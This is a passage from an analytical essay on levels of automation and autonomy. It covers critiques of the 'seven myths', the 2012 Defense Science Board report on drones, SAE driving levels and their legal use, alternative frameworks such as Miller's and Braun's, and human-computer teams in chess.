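The last myth claims that full autonomy is both possible and desirable, but either claim can be true without the other. A fully autonomous weapon might be possible but undesirable, for example, and people might want a fully autonomous household robot that can't yet be built.

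Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that full autonomy, in the simplistic sense people usually intend, is "barely possible". It is unclear what "barely" means. If full autonomy requires competence in every task and situation, their own argument against the fourth myth implies that it is impossible for both people and machines, whatever the technical progress. If it only requires competence at one narrow task in suitable conditions, a thermostat already has it. The interesting case in between is a machine that does a whole job that now takes a skilled person, including the parts nobody planned for. Whether that is possible depends on how machines develop and can't be settled by a definition of autonomy.

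"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" disputes the claim that full autonomy is always desirable. One bad case would be enough to refute it, but the paper goes further and argues that the promised benefits of automation often fail to appear. One reason it gives is Woods and Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace, so a more efficient tool does not lighten the workload. This is a problem for anyone who buys a machine to give staff a rest, though it may suit a manager who wants more output.

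This evidence also doesn't fully support the claim about full autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues support their case with a table of promised and actual effects, and most of the problems in it affect people who still work with the machine. They have more to keep track of, need new skills, and lose the context they need to make decisions. These problems are a reason to be careful about partial automation, but most of them would disappear if nobody were left in the work, so someone could read the table as an argument for automating everything.

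Bradshaw and colleagues make a stronger case against full autonomy when they discuss the other myths. They say that only people can be held responsible for what a machine does, and that software that performs very well in the conditions its designers foresaw can fail badly when conditions change. Both problems remain when a machine works alone, and the second may get worse if nobody is watching. Still, they call research on more capable machines essential and accept that unsupervised work is sometimes desirable or necessary, such as when a spacecraft has minutes to save itself and its controllers are hours away by radio.

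### Does anyone believe the myths?

Like the critics' earlier papers, the 2013 article is a magazine essay without new data. It also relies heavily on its four authors' own work, since 14 of its 22 references have at least one of them as an author.

A bigger weakness is that the article names few people who believe the myths. Belief in the second myth is the best documented, by the 2007 survey and by the Defense Science Board's report that the military services were building roadmaps on levels. For the seventh, Bradshaw and colleagues quote nobody who thinks that full autonomy is always desirable, and such a person would be hard to find. The fourth, "autonomous systems are autonomous", is closer to a play on words than to a belief.

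They could fairly answer that people often act on assumptions they would never defend aloud. An official who would reject the seventh myth may still approve budgets as if it were true. Showing this would require evidence from budgets, staffing plans and training schedules, which the 2013 article doesn't examine.

*Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) examines one such case, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which in 2003 shot down a British and an American aircraft after mistaking them for missiles, killing three airmen. Tests since the 1980s had shown that the system could misclassify what it was tracking, but that information had not reached the crews' training. After the previous Gulf War, the Army had put less experienced people in Patriot crews and cut back their training. In the researchers' paraphrase, one officer explained that the Army had thought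 automation did not require well-trained crews.

Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw count this as an instance of the fifth myth. The Army's belief was weaker than the myth, since the Army still expected to have crews and only thought they could be less expert, but the Army did act on that belief.

The critics have changed their own wording in the same direction. In 2014 the sixth myth became the belief that more automation guarantees less mental work, and the seventh that adding automation makes complex work simpler. By 2018 Hoffman and colleagues were describing the beliefs that automation reduces the need for manpower, requires less training and reduces errors. A procurement officer might well make any of these claims, and an investigator could check them by counting crew members, hours of training and mistakes.

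## Why the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to abandon levels

In March 2010 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked the Defense Science Board how the armed forces could make better use of autonomy. The commissioning memo called for "more aggressive application of autonomy" and a roadmap for realising its battlefield potential as quickly as possible. A task force worked on the question until October 2011. The Board released the task force's report in July 2012 and told the Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy, including as roadmaps.

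The task force had twelve members. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of Draper Laboratory chaired it, and the others included two retired generals, a retired admiral, several academics and employees of large defence contractors. Woods was the only one of the critics on the task force, but Murphy had written with him about responsible robotics in 2009, in the same magazine that carried the critics' essays. The task force also cited the 2004 paper on team players and warned against the "Substitution Myth" by name.

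So the 2012 report is not independent confirmation of the critique, but it drew on more than the critics' work. The task force heard 24 briefings from the armed services, research agencies and manufacturers, and its officers and contractors had no obvious reason to favour one school of researchers.

### The case against levels

The task force reviewed many Department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they gave designers little help. One reason is that a machine can be at several levels at once. Suppose a drone flies between waypoints by itself while a person steers its camera. The flying belongs near the top of the ten-level scale and the camera work at the bottom, so no single number describes the drone.

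The division of work also changes during a mission, so a level of automation that fits one part may not fit another. An operator may let the drone fly itself on the way out, then take over much of the work when a new target appears or the weather worsens.

These objections are good ones against rating a whole vehicle for a whole mission, but weaker against rating one function at one moment. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan intended something close to the second use. His scale described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Later planners misread it to mean that people hand over complete tasks, that a vehicle stays at one level, and that each level is harder to build than the one below.

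The complaint is therefore more about the planners than about Sheridan, and the recommendation goes further than the argument for it. If the scale works as a vocabulary, the Department could have stopped using it as a roadmap and kept it for describing what a machine is doing. The task force doesn't explain why that use should go too. It even has its own scale, calling autonomy "a continuum" that runs from complete human control to broad delegation under light supervision. In its chapter on operations, it refers to space systems with "limited to full autonomy", although elsewhere it insists that systems, like soldiers, are never fully autonomous.

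The most serious charge is that roadmaps organized by level lead to brittle designs, which work in the conditions their builders expected but fail in others. When a service plans by level, its milestones are functions that the computer must perform, so engineers neglect less visible work, such as the displays that let an operator confirm that the machine is still following the mission's priorities. The services then have to add people to make up for these shortcomings.

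This is plausible, but the task force doesn't trace any brittle design to a particular roadmap. Its history of military drones suggests another cause. The services rushed prototypes to Iraq and Afghanistan before formal operational testing was complete. Engineers had designed these aircraft for remote control, concentrating first on the aircraft and then on the operator's control station. They gave autonomy little attention, so a mistaken theory of autonomy can't explain much of what went wrong.

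The task force has two smaller complaints. The services, and even groups within one service, had spent time and money on competing definitions of autonomy. Levels also add to commanders' fear of machines that escape control. That fear is understandable, since the top level of the best-known scale is a computer that ignores the person, and every step up looks like a step towards it.

### The framework that was to replace levels

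The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework that has three views of a design. It called the framework a candidate for the Department to refine.

The first view covers cognitive echelons, the ranks in a chain of command that each make different kinds of decisions. A pilot and a sensor operator control one vehicle. A section leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. At each echelon, the designer considers which functions should go to the computer, which to the person and which to both. Most existing automation served the lowest echelon. Higher up, staff often assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although the task force thought planning software was well suited to the job.

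The second view follows the mission's timeline. Before take-off, software can plan a route and some alternatives while people set limits on what it may decide. During the flight, it can check for failures and signs that the plan is out of date. At the end, it can sort the data and land the aircraft. Developers had mostly worked on the routine middle of the mission, such as following a planned route.

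The third view consists of five trade-offs. The task force compares autonomy to a balloon: more autonomy expands what a system can do, but neglecting any of the trade-offs can burst the balloon.

| Trade-off | What the designer balances | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against resilience in others | More precise results in situations people understand well | Brittleness |
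| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | Commitment to a wrong plan, or difficulty revising it |
| Impact | Centralised against distributed action | Actions suited to the right echelon | High coordination cost |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | A balance between the area covered and the detail seen | Data overload and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, because the handling of risk fits the goals and context | Breakdown of collaboration and coordination |

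A route planner can illustrate the second trade-off. If it assumes the weather hasn't changed, it saves computing time, but that can keep it from detecting a storm. The fifth trade-off is the vaguest. It seems to mean that a soldier who can safely leave short-term tasks to the machine is free to think about the mission. If people misjudge what to delegate, they trust the machine too much or too little, and units may blame one another for its failures.

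This is more useful to a designer than a level because it names specific kinds of harm and gives warning signs for most of them, such as training that costs more than promised. It doesn't tell the designer how much brittleness to accept in return for greater precision. The task force says balancing the first trade-off would require "a formal measure of brittleness". In a briefing on the findings, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, Murphy and Shields (2012) recommended creating new methods to quantify the trade-offs, coordination cost and resilience. Without such methods, a designer comparing two options would probably have to build and test both, which is the same problem the critics see in levels.

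The framework also keeps function allocation, which the critics wanted to leave behind, so the task force accepted their diagnosis more fully than their proposed remedy. The framework's first stated purpose is to focus design on "the explicit allocation of cognitive functions" between human and computer, although this allocation varies with echelon and mission phase and takes account of the burden of coordination. A designer could fill in all three views without working out what the person and the machine each need from the other, which is where Johnson and colleagues would begin.

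### What the drone figures show

The task force illustrates several of the trade-offs with military drones, especially the Predator, a remotely flown aircraft used for surveillance and later for strikes. It counts drone operations in orbits, also called combat air patrols, each maintained 24 hours a day.

Under the heading of fitness, it reports that planners had expected about 20 orbits for reconnaissance and finding targets. Demand then grew to 85 orbits, flown around the clock to cover whole areas. It was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single orbit. At that rate, 20 orbits would take 3,400 people and 85 would take 14,450. The Air Force was flying about 57, which would take 9,690.

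These totals partly reflect demand for orbits, which more than quadrupled and would have required far more people even if the aircraft had been perfectly designed. Brittleness could explain only why each orbit needed so many people. The task force says that the services often added staff to work around the machines' limitations, but it doesn't compare the 170 people per orbit with the number planners had expected, so it is unclear how many of them were there because of poor design.

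The figures on perspectives are about data overload. The Predator collected so much more data that reviewing it took 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of what the aircraft collected reached the soldier on foot. The second number is hard to interpret because most surveillance footage probably shows nothing a particular soldier needs, and a good analyst would hold it back. To show a failure, we would need to know how often the other 95% contained something a soldier needed. The Defense Science Board doesn't report that, and it gives no source for either number.

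The figures do show that unmanned aircraft still needed many people. About a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones were processing sensor data, and the Air Force called staffing its unmanned aircraft its most critical personnel problem. This is evidence against expecting unmanned aircraft to save on salaries. But people still flew these aircraft from the ground, so the figures are better evidence about remote control than about autonomy. One of the examples supports more automation, since the task force says that 30% of the Predator's operating costs could be cut if the aircraft took off and landed by itself.

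New sensors strengthened the case for automation. The task force estimated that each orbit needed 19 analysts, and expected new wide-area cameras to raise that number to as many as 2,000. No air force could staff dozens of orbits on that scale, so software would have to find most of the events worth a person's attention.

### More autonomy with fewer people

Although the task force rejected levels, its main finding was that the services made too little use of proven autonomous technology, such as automatic landing and route-planning software. It expected increased autonomy to reduce the number of people needed, which mattered because defence budgets were about to shrink.

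Two soldiers often operated each small drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The task force thought existing software could replace them with "a single, part-time operator who is assigned multiple units". Under its proposal, the operator would name a kind of object to look for and an area to search. The software would work out the flight path and raise an alert when it detected something of interest.

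Fifteen pages later the Defense Science Board gives reasons to doubt this. A programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had shown one operator controlling four aircraft in normal conditions, but had not explored what would happen if an aircraft failed or the situation suddenly changed. The more an operator is absorbed in another task, the harder it is to step in and fix a fault. The task force also rejects the comparison with an air traffic controller, who can handle many aircraft because each has its own pilot to deal with trouble, while a drone operator has to act as the pilot of every aircraft that gets into trouble.

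A part-time operator with several drones is an extreme case of what this warning describes. The task force doesn't reconcile the two passages, though it could have by limiting the proposal to small, cheap drones, where an occasional loss might be acceptable if it frees a soldier. In its acquisition chapter, it expects one operator to manage several much larger aircraft, and on the same page it urges caution about the substitution myth. Murphy and Shields's briefing contains the same tension. They hope to "reduce manpower" but list among the consequences of unmanned systems that coordinating joint activity may take more people.

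The task force may have seen no conflict, because it expected savings only from machines designed around their operators. That position is reasonable, but it means the predicted savings depended on machines nobody had yet built. The drones already in use that the task force describes had needed more people than expected.

### What happened to levels after 2012

The Pentagon quickly took up parts of the advice. In March 2015, the group that coordinates the Department's autonomy research, which had a budget of $149 million that year, briefed industry on its plans in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015). An early slide on the 2012 report repeats the three-part framework and two other recommendations. The group's four research areas closely match the four that the task force wanted emphasised, including cooperation between people and machines and better testing.

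The slide omits the advice to abandon levels. The same briefing calls for machines that allow "different levels of authority, control, and collaboration", and for a system that can adjust the level of authority as the situation changes. These levels need not form a single scale, and changing them during a mission answers one of the task force's objections. Two years later, Schuette opened a new edition of the briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, with the same summary of the framework.

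The Air Force kept levels more openly. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published by the U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist under Mica Endsley, has a section headed "Levels of Autonomy". Three years earlier, the task force had headed a section "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The task force had also cited a 1997 paper by Kaber and Endsley on operators who lose track of what a machine is doing. The paper's title recommends intermediate levels of automation.

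Endsley's document is nevertheless consistent with much of the critics' outlook. It calls for people and machines to work as a team with a shared understanding of the situation, and describes past automation as brittle and designed with too little thought for its operators. It assigns levels to functions instead of whole aircraft, from fully manual through recommendations and supervised control to fully autonomous. Control of a function can pass back and forth, and the person usually chooses when. This avoids the mistake of giving a vehicle a single level for a whole mission. But the document also predicts that many Air Force systems will evolve "towards increasing levels of autonomy" over several decades, which is close to the roadmap thinking the task force had objected to.

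The Board returned to the subject with a different emphasis. Tucker (2014) reported in *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* that Under Secretary of Defense Frank Kendall had commissioned a study of what was holding back greater use of autonomy. Kendall wanted to know which activities machines could not yet perform autonomously and when they needed human intervention. In the resulting report, the Defense Science Board (2016) warned that the Department of Defense must adopt autonomy faster or lose its advantage over adversaries who are adopting it too.

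The 2016 study cites the seven myths article to support the point that no machine or person is truly autonomous, so it sometimes uses the term "autonomous capabilities" instead of "autonomous systems". It groups technology under four headings (sense, think and decide, act, and team) and lists what is available today, what is likely soon and what may take much longer. For example, it lists object recognition as available and understanding a whole scene as a long-term possibility.

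This shows that planners can map future technology without levels, but dropping levels may not fix the problem the task force had found in roadmaps. Three of the four headings concern what the machine can do by itself, so the 2012 objection to milestones based on computer functions would apply to much of this list.

The Board did not end the argument over definitions either, which its own task force had called a waste of time and money. In 2012 the task force counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. In 2016 the Board excluded machines that only follow fixed rules and required an autonomous system to put together and choose its own courses of action. CNA (2017), a study for the Department, still found the meaning of autonomy unsettled and referred to unmanned systems with "higher levels of autonomy".

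Air Force thinkers kept looking for a better way to describe such machines. In *Autonomous Horizons*, the second volume of the series that Endsley began, Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019) relate a machine's proficiency to its flexibility and to the trust people place in it, and include a "modified automation taxonomy". *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, warned that the lack of a shared understanding of autonomy could confuse the development of drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft. It asked the Air Force to adopt a new framework, ten years after the task force had offered one. It also considered an existing set of levels from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but objected that they did not specifically address aircraft. The Mitchell Institute's longer report (2022) proposes a framework with one part for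 warfighters and another for engineers.

Researchers, too, kept using levels alongside the ideas meant to replace them. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a testbed for finding out when to adjust "autonomy levels or task allocations" between people and machines. The factors it considers include workload, trust and interdependence.

Levels survived in defence documents, though often in a looser form that applies to single functions and can change during a mission. One likely reason is that the armed forces have to decide who may authorise what. In November 2012, four months after the task force's report, the Pentagon issued new guidelines on autonomous weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted. Endsley's document calls human decision-making over the use of force "a fundamental requirement". Such a rule has to specify how far a machine may go before a person must decide. Unlike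 the five trade-offs, an ordered scale of authority can express that limit directly.

Plans for drone wingmen show both why people still talk about levels and why the task force distrusted them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these aircraft will fly and manoeuvre with "varying levels of independence" while a human flight leader monitors them and steps in only when necessary. The leader must also verify and consent to any use of weapons. Each aircraft would therefore have wide freedom in flying but very little in firing, and a single level could not describe both.

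## The case for keeping levels

Defenders of levels argue that the levels describe an arrangement without recommending it, that critics have attacked a summary of the original scale rather than the scale itself, that a person's authority over a machine really does vary, and that regulators and the public need a short vocabulary. Few of them think that a number from one to ten is enough to design a machine.

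### Describing without prescribing

Sheridan wrote in 2018 that the levels were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga's *Unsafe At Any Level*, 2020). Sheridan doubts that anyone can prescribe such a design and, in remarks from the same year quoted by EE World Online, expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". On this view, an engineer can use the ten levels to state who decides what, but needs another way to judge whether the arrangement is good.

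The fullest defence of this kind is *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), which treats the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains which functions people automate, not as a method for engineers. De Winter and Dodou judge the list by six criteria: plausible assumptions, a reasonable explanation, parts that make sense, simplicity, a good fit with what people observe, and application to new cases. They think it passes because it captures the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when a machine does it better than a person. More detailed methods tend to apply only to narrow problems. One uses the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long the car should wait between messages to the driver, and de Winter and Dodou doubt that it would work outside a laboratory.

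Defenders of levels also apply these standards to the critics. Theories about how people and machines complement each other don't specify whether a designer should automate a particular function, and it is hard to see what result would refute them. The complaint is fair, and it applies to much of the theory of joint activity.

But the regularity de Winter and Dodou describe is compatible with the critique. They are answering Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who don't deny that designers automate what machines do well, but say that doing so gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Fitts also came to regret the list, and in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading", as de Winter and Dodou report. De Winter and Dodou's claim that reasoning from cases and improvising remain human work in highly automated systems is also much less convincing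 now than it was in 2011.

Some defenders claim that levels do more than describe. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered their 2000 model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated". Even a scale meant only to describe can narrow a designer's choices. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, complain that research on levels makes it seem as if the only way to improve how people and machines interact is to turn the level up or down and measure the effect. Their own work on highly automated nuclear plants raised other questions, such as whether one crew member should deal with the automation privately or the whole crew should hear the exchange. They found no useful guidance on this in the research on levels. Sheridan's caveat is therefore a good answer to the charge that he misled people, but a weaker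 answer to the charge that the scale itself is misleading.

### The 1978 table and its summary

The short list that most people know differs from the table that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, and some of the differences matter:

| Level | 1978 table | 2000 summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
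| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action |
| 10 | The computer does the job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the person if it decides the person should know | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

The 1978 table also has arrows linking the human's functions to the computer's, which the summary leaves out. At level 2, for example, the human requests options, the computer gets them, and the human selects one and starts the action.

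So a defender can say that the original scale already included some of the interdependence that critics find missing. The original was also less alarming, since only the summary describes a computer that ignores people. This bears on the Defense Science Board's view that levels added to commanders' fear of machines that escape control.

This defence answers critics who have read only the short list, but not Johnson and colleagues, who found gaps among the human's functions in the full table. The arrows show the order in which the parties act, but not what a person would have to know to approve an action sensibly. Defenders also can't blame the short list on careless readers, since Sheridan co-wrote the paper that made it famous.

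### Authority as a variable

Whatever the faults of the scales, designers can change who decides, and researchers can study it. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, and had thirty people do the task under various combinations, with occasional automation failures.

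People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Having the computer select the option reduced workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. These findings are useful to designers, and researchers could not have made them without varying which tasks the person and the computer did.

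Endsley still defends levels on these grounds but now gives them a smaller role. *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) treats the level as one variable in a broader model of how people oversee autonomous systems. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley also describes an "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when needed. This problem would be hard to state without some notion of more and less automation. The critics need that notion too, since they warn that more automation brings drawbacks as well as benefits.

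That notion need not be a single scale, and the 1999 experiment gives a reason to doubt that a single scale would work. When the person and computer generated options together, they performed worse than when either did it alone. If shared work sits between human work and computer work on a scale, one would expect its results to fall between theirs. The experiment supports treating the division of authority as a variable, but it also shows that performance need not rise or fall steadily along the scale.

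In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) thinks simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer these concerns. Contributors to the 2018 journal exchange disagreed about whether any such model predicts how people perform in complex work.

### The levels of driving automation

The best-known levels today describe cars. SAE International, a body that writes engineering standards, defines six of them in its standard J3016, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has adopted them:

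| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who copes if the feature cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The feature does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Feature | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Feature | Feature | A person, when the feature asks |
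| 4 | High Driving Automation | Feature | Feature | Feature |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Feature | Feature | Feature |

A level describes a driving feature while it is switched on, rather than the whole car. One car might have a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a level 2 feature for other roads. For levels 1 to 4, the manufacturer also states the conditions in which the feature is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, which SAE calls the operational design domain. A level 5 feature has to work wherever a competent human driver could drive.

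A slow shuttle on a single campus loop and a taxi that drives itself across a city can both be at level 4. Stating the operating conditions along with the level answers the critics' complaint about ratings given on their own, but people often leave the conditions out.

According to the standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A feature that can complete most trips unaided is still at level 2 if its manufacturer designed it for a driver who supervises. Canellas and Haga object to assigning levels by design intent, but this practice makes the levels useful to a regulator, who needs to know whom the manufacturer expects to watch the road.

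### What the law does with levels

In the United States, legal duties depend on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. California requires a permit to test or deploy cars with level 3 to 5 features on public roads, but not cars with only level 2 features. Under an order it amended in June 2025, NHTSA asks manufacturers for fewer crash reports about level 2 features than about higher-level ones. Regulators could write such rules without numbered levels, but they would still need an agreed way to distinguish features that help a driver from those that replace the driver.

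A level does not determine who pays after a crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, a level 2 feature, and awarded about $243 million against the company. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone, and the definition of level 2 makes watching the road entirely the driver's job. Canellas and Haga had argued in 2020 that manufacturers could be liable for crashes like this. A court can ask whether the designer should have foreseen the accident, and researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at monitoring machines for long periods.

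Britain has legislated without SAE's levels. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, a car can be authorised as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified conditions with nobody monitoring it. Once it is authorised, a company becomes responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for it. The Act supports the defenders' claim that the law needs clear categories of who is in charge, but it also suggests that two categories may be enough, instead of SAE's six.

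### What drivers make of them

Two categories might also suit drivers better. At level 2 the feature does more than at level 1, but the driver must still watch the road. At level 3 the feature takes over that duty, although the car may seem to the driver to behave the same way. The level rises by one each time, so the numbers don't show that the second change matters much more to the driver.

*Unsafe At Any Level* cites a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with such features. Many were willing to do other things or look away from the road, and the researchers thought these owners might not understand that they still had to pay attention. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* also finds that consumers are often confused about what their cars can do. It proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding", at least until there are better ways to teach them.

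This evidence shows that drivers misunderstand their role, but not that the levels cause the misunderstanding. Most buyers have probably never read the standard, and a name like "Autopilot" may mislead them more than any level number. The evidence still weakens the claim that the public needs this vocabulary.

Other defenders want to keep the levels but improve them. Kaber pointed to SAE's adoption of a scale as evidence that levels are useful, but also proposed changing it. EE World Online reports that Kaber's version of level 3 gives the person more to do in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and stepping in. According to *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), such changes are meant to spell out how each division of work affects the driver's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal driving and when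 something goes wrong. This would make the levels more informative, but longer and harder to remember.

Practitioners outside the car industry have been less enthusiastic. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an official US report on flight automation, which found that several airlines had begun with rigid levels and then dropped them. Pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, and these combinations don't form a single order. The airlines now let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

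Pilots and drilling engineers are trained on their equipment and can learn its features one by one. Regulators and car buyers have to compare many products without that training, so the argument for keeping levels is stronger for them. The need for such comparisons probably also explains why people keep inventing new scales, including several recent ones for AI agents.

### Miller's middle view

Christopher Miller, who designs systems that let people delegate work to machines, takes a position between the two sides. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005), he calls levels "a convenient parsing" of the many ways people and machines can interact. Levels divide something that has no natural divisions, and anyone who uses them should remember what the divisions leave out.

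Miller describes three ways in which a subordinate, human or machine, can have more autonomy, called abstraction, authority and aggregation. An assistant told to "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has a more abstract task than one told which flight to book. An assistant who can buy the tickets without asking has more authority than one who needs approval. Aggregation refers to the resources a subordinate controls, so an assistant who can spend $5,000 has more of it than one who must ask about anything over $100. Sheridan's scale mainly covers authority, and the 2000 model adds a rough version of abstraction by dividing the work into four types.

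Miller distinguishes seven degrees of authority, from none to full, and a supervisor can choose a different one for each part of a job. In one example, a drone has to get airborne, fly to a target, photograph it and finish the mission. It might need approval to take off, have full authority over the flight, and only recommend how to take the photographs. Seven choices for each of four parts give 2,401 possible arrangements, even before considering resources, so many different arrangements must share a level on a ten-level scale.

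According to Kaber's summary of Miller's 2018 contribution, dividing a complex problem into levels can still help to isolate how some features of automation affect human performance. *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, by Braun, Flad and Hohmann, quotes Miller's caution that any set of levels "will omit detail that might be critical".

Braun and colleagues try to avoid this cost by replacing levels with a continuous measure. SAE's levels have no good place for shared control, in which the driver and the car both act on the same pedal or wheel at once. So they measure how far the automation reduces the driver's options:

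α = 1 − (options with the automation ÷ options when driving manually)

Here "options" measures how wide a range of actions the driver can take with little effort. α ranges from 0, when the automation changes nothing, to 1, when it leaves the driver no choice.

They apply this to a simulated car approaching a stationary one from 150 metres away. The first system starts pushing back on the accelerator pedal at 100 metres, begins braking at 50, and forces a stop from 30. Its average score is 0.56. A second system pushes back twice as hard and scores 0.57. A third pushes equally hard but starts at 130 metres and scores 0.64.

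This measure captures differences that a level would miss, but it still places every system on a single scale. To score a whole car, Braun and colleagues average the scores for its separate movements. A car with fully automatic braking and fully manual steering would score (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and so would a car that half-automates both, though a driver would have to do very different things in each. A finer scale doesn't solve this problem, which comes from using one dimension where Miller uses three.

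### What both sides accept

By 2018 the more careful defenders of levels had given up much of what the critics attacked. Both sides accept that automation changes the work left to people, that people are poor monitors of machines that rarely fail, and that one number can't describe a whole vehicle throughout a mission. Jamieson and Skraaning warn the critics that treating teamwork as the only thing that matters could narrow a designer's thinking just as levels have.

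Some researchers now combine levels with coactive design. Kaber suggests using a scale of levels at the start of a project to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, then using coactive design for detailed design and testing. Critics can object that the early division of work may already have hidden better options. Kaber gives part of the reason for this objection, warning that designers who do not consider early on how people will work with the machine may later have to rebuild it or train its operators to cope with a bad design.

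## The case that capable machines can simply take over the work

People who expect capable machines to take over whole jobs can accept that automation changes the work left to people. They think that work is temporary because people and machines depend on each other mainly where machines are still weak.

Hard interdependence exists only while the machine lacks something the task requires, so each new ability removes some of it. Soft interdependence, where help is useful but not essential, lasts longer. But a helper adds something only by knowing or noticing what the machine doesn't, and this happens less often as machines improve. Someone still has to brief the helper and wait for an answer, so eventually the help isn't worth the time and effort.

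A helper can also introduce errors. Imagine a person who reviews a machine's answers, correcting 40% of the wrong ones and spoiling 4% of the right ones. Over 1,000 answers, the effect depends on how good the machine is:

| Machine's wrong answers | Wrong answers the person corrects | Right answers the person spoils | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 48 more right answers |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 18 fewer right answers |

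The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, and corrects as many errors as they introduce when the machine gets one answer in eleven wrong. A sensible reviewer would overrule a better machine less often, but the machine's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that people will always do the new tasks automation creates. The electronic calculator took over the work of human calculators, but it could not do the jobs they moved on to. An AI with general cognitive skills might be able to, because it could learn new jobs as they arose. By the same reasoning, one machine could take over the job of monitoring another.

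If this is right, a human partner should add a lot at first, then a little, and finally nothing, or even make the results worse. Chess is the best-known case where this has happened.

### Human-machine teams in chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes both events and the idea that followed, of having people and computers play as partners to produce better chess than either could alone.

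In 2005 the website Playchess.com ran a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any mixture of people and computers. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's account of it. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, including the chess supercomputer Hydra. Two amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into positions, and concluded that a "better process" could outweigh both a stronger player and a stronger machine.

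Freestyle teams did have an advantage over computers alone, but the statistics show a less dramatic one than the story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, compares 850 performances from the eight freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by computers alone. Regan used a 2013 chess program to analyze the games. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's preferred moves. Their average error was slightly larger than the computers', though the computers with the smallest average errors had played at slower time limits.

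Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen, describes how people could help chess programs. They could steer the search towards promising moves, manage the clock, and set traps for an opponent whose program had known patterns of play. They could also notice where several programs gave different answers and have them analyse the position again. Most of these advantages shrink as programs improve. Around 2008 the best teams of people and computers had beaten computers alone in ninety-minute games. By 2013 some players thought that people no longer helped at that speed, although they still did when they had a day for each move. Cowen expected that even the most talented human partners would eventually add nothing, and suggested that the same might one day be true of people who help computers to read medical scans.

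By 2018 the program AlphaZero had again changed the prospects for cooperation between people and machines in chess. Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) called such cooperation "a loser right now", but left open the possibility that people would return to judge between several programs as strong as AlphaZero.

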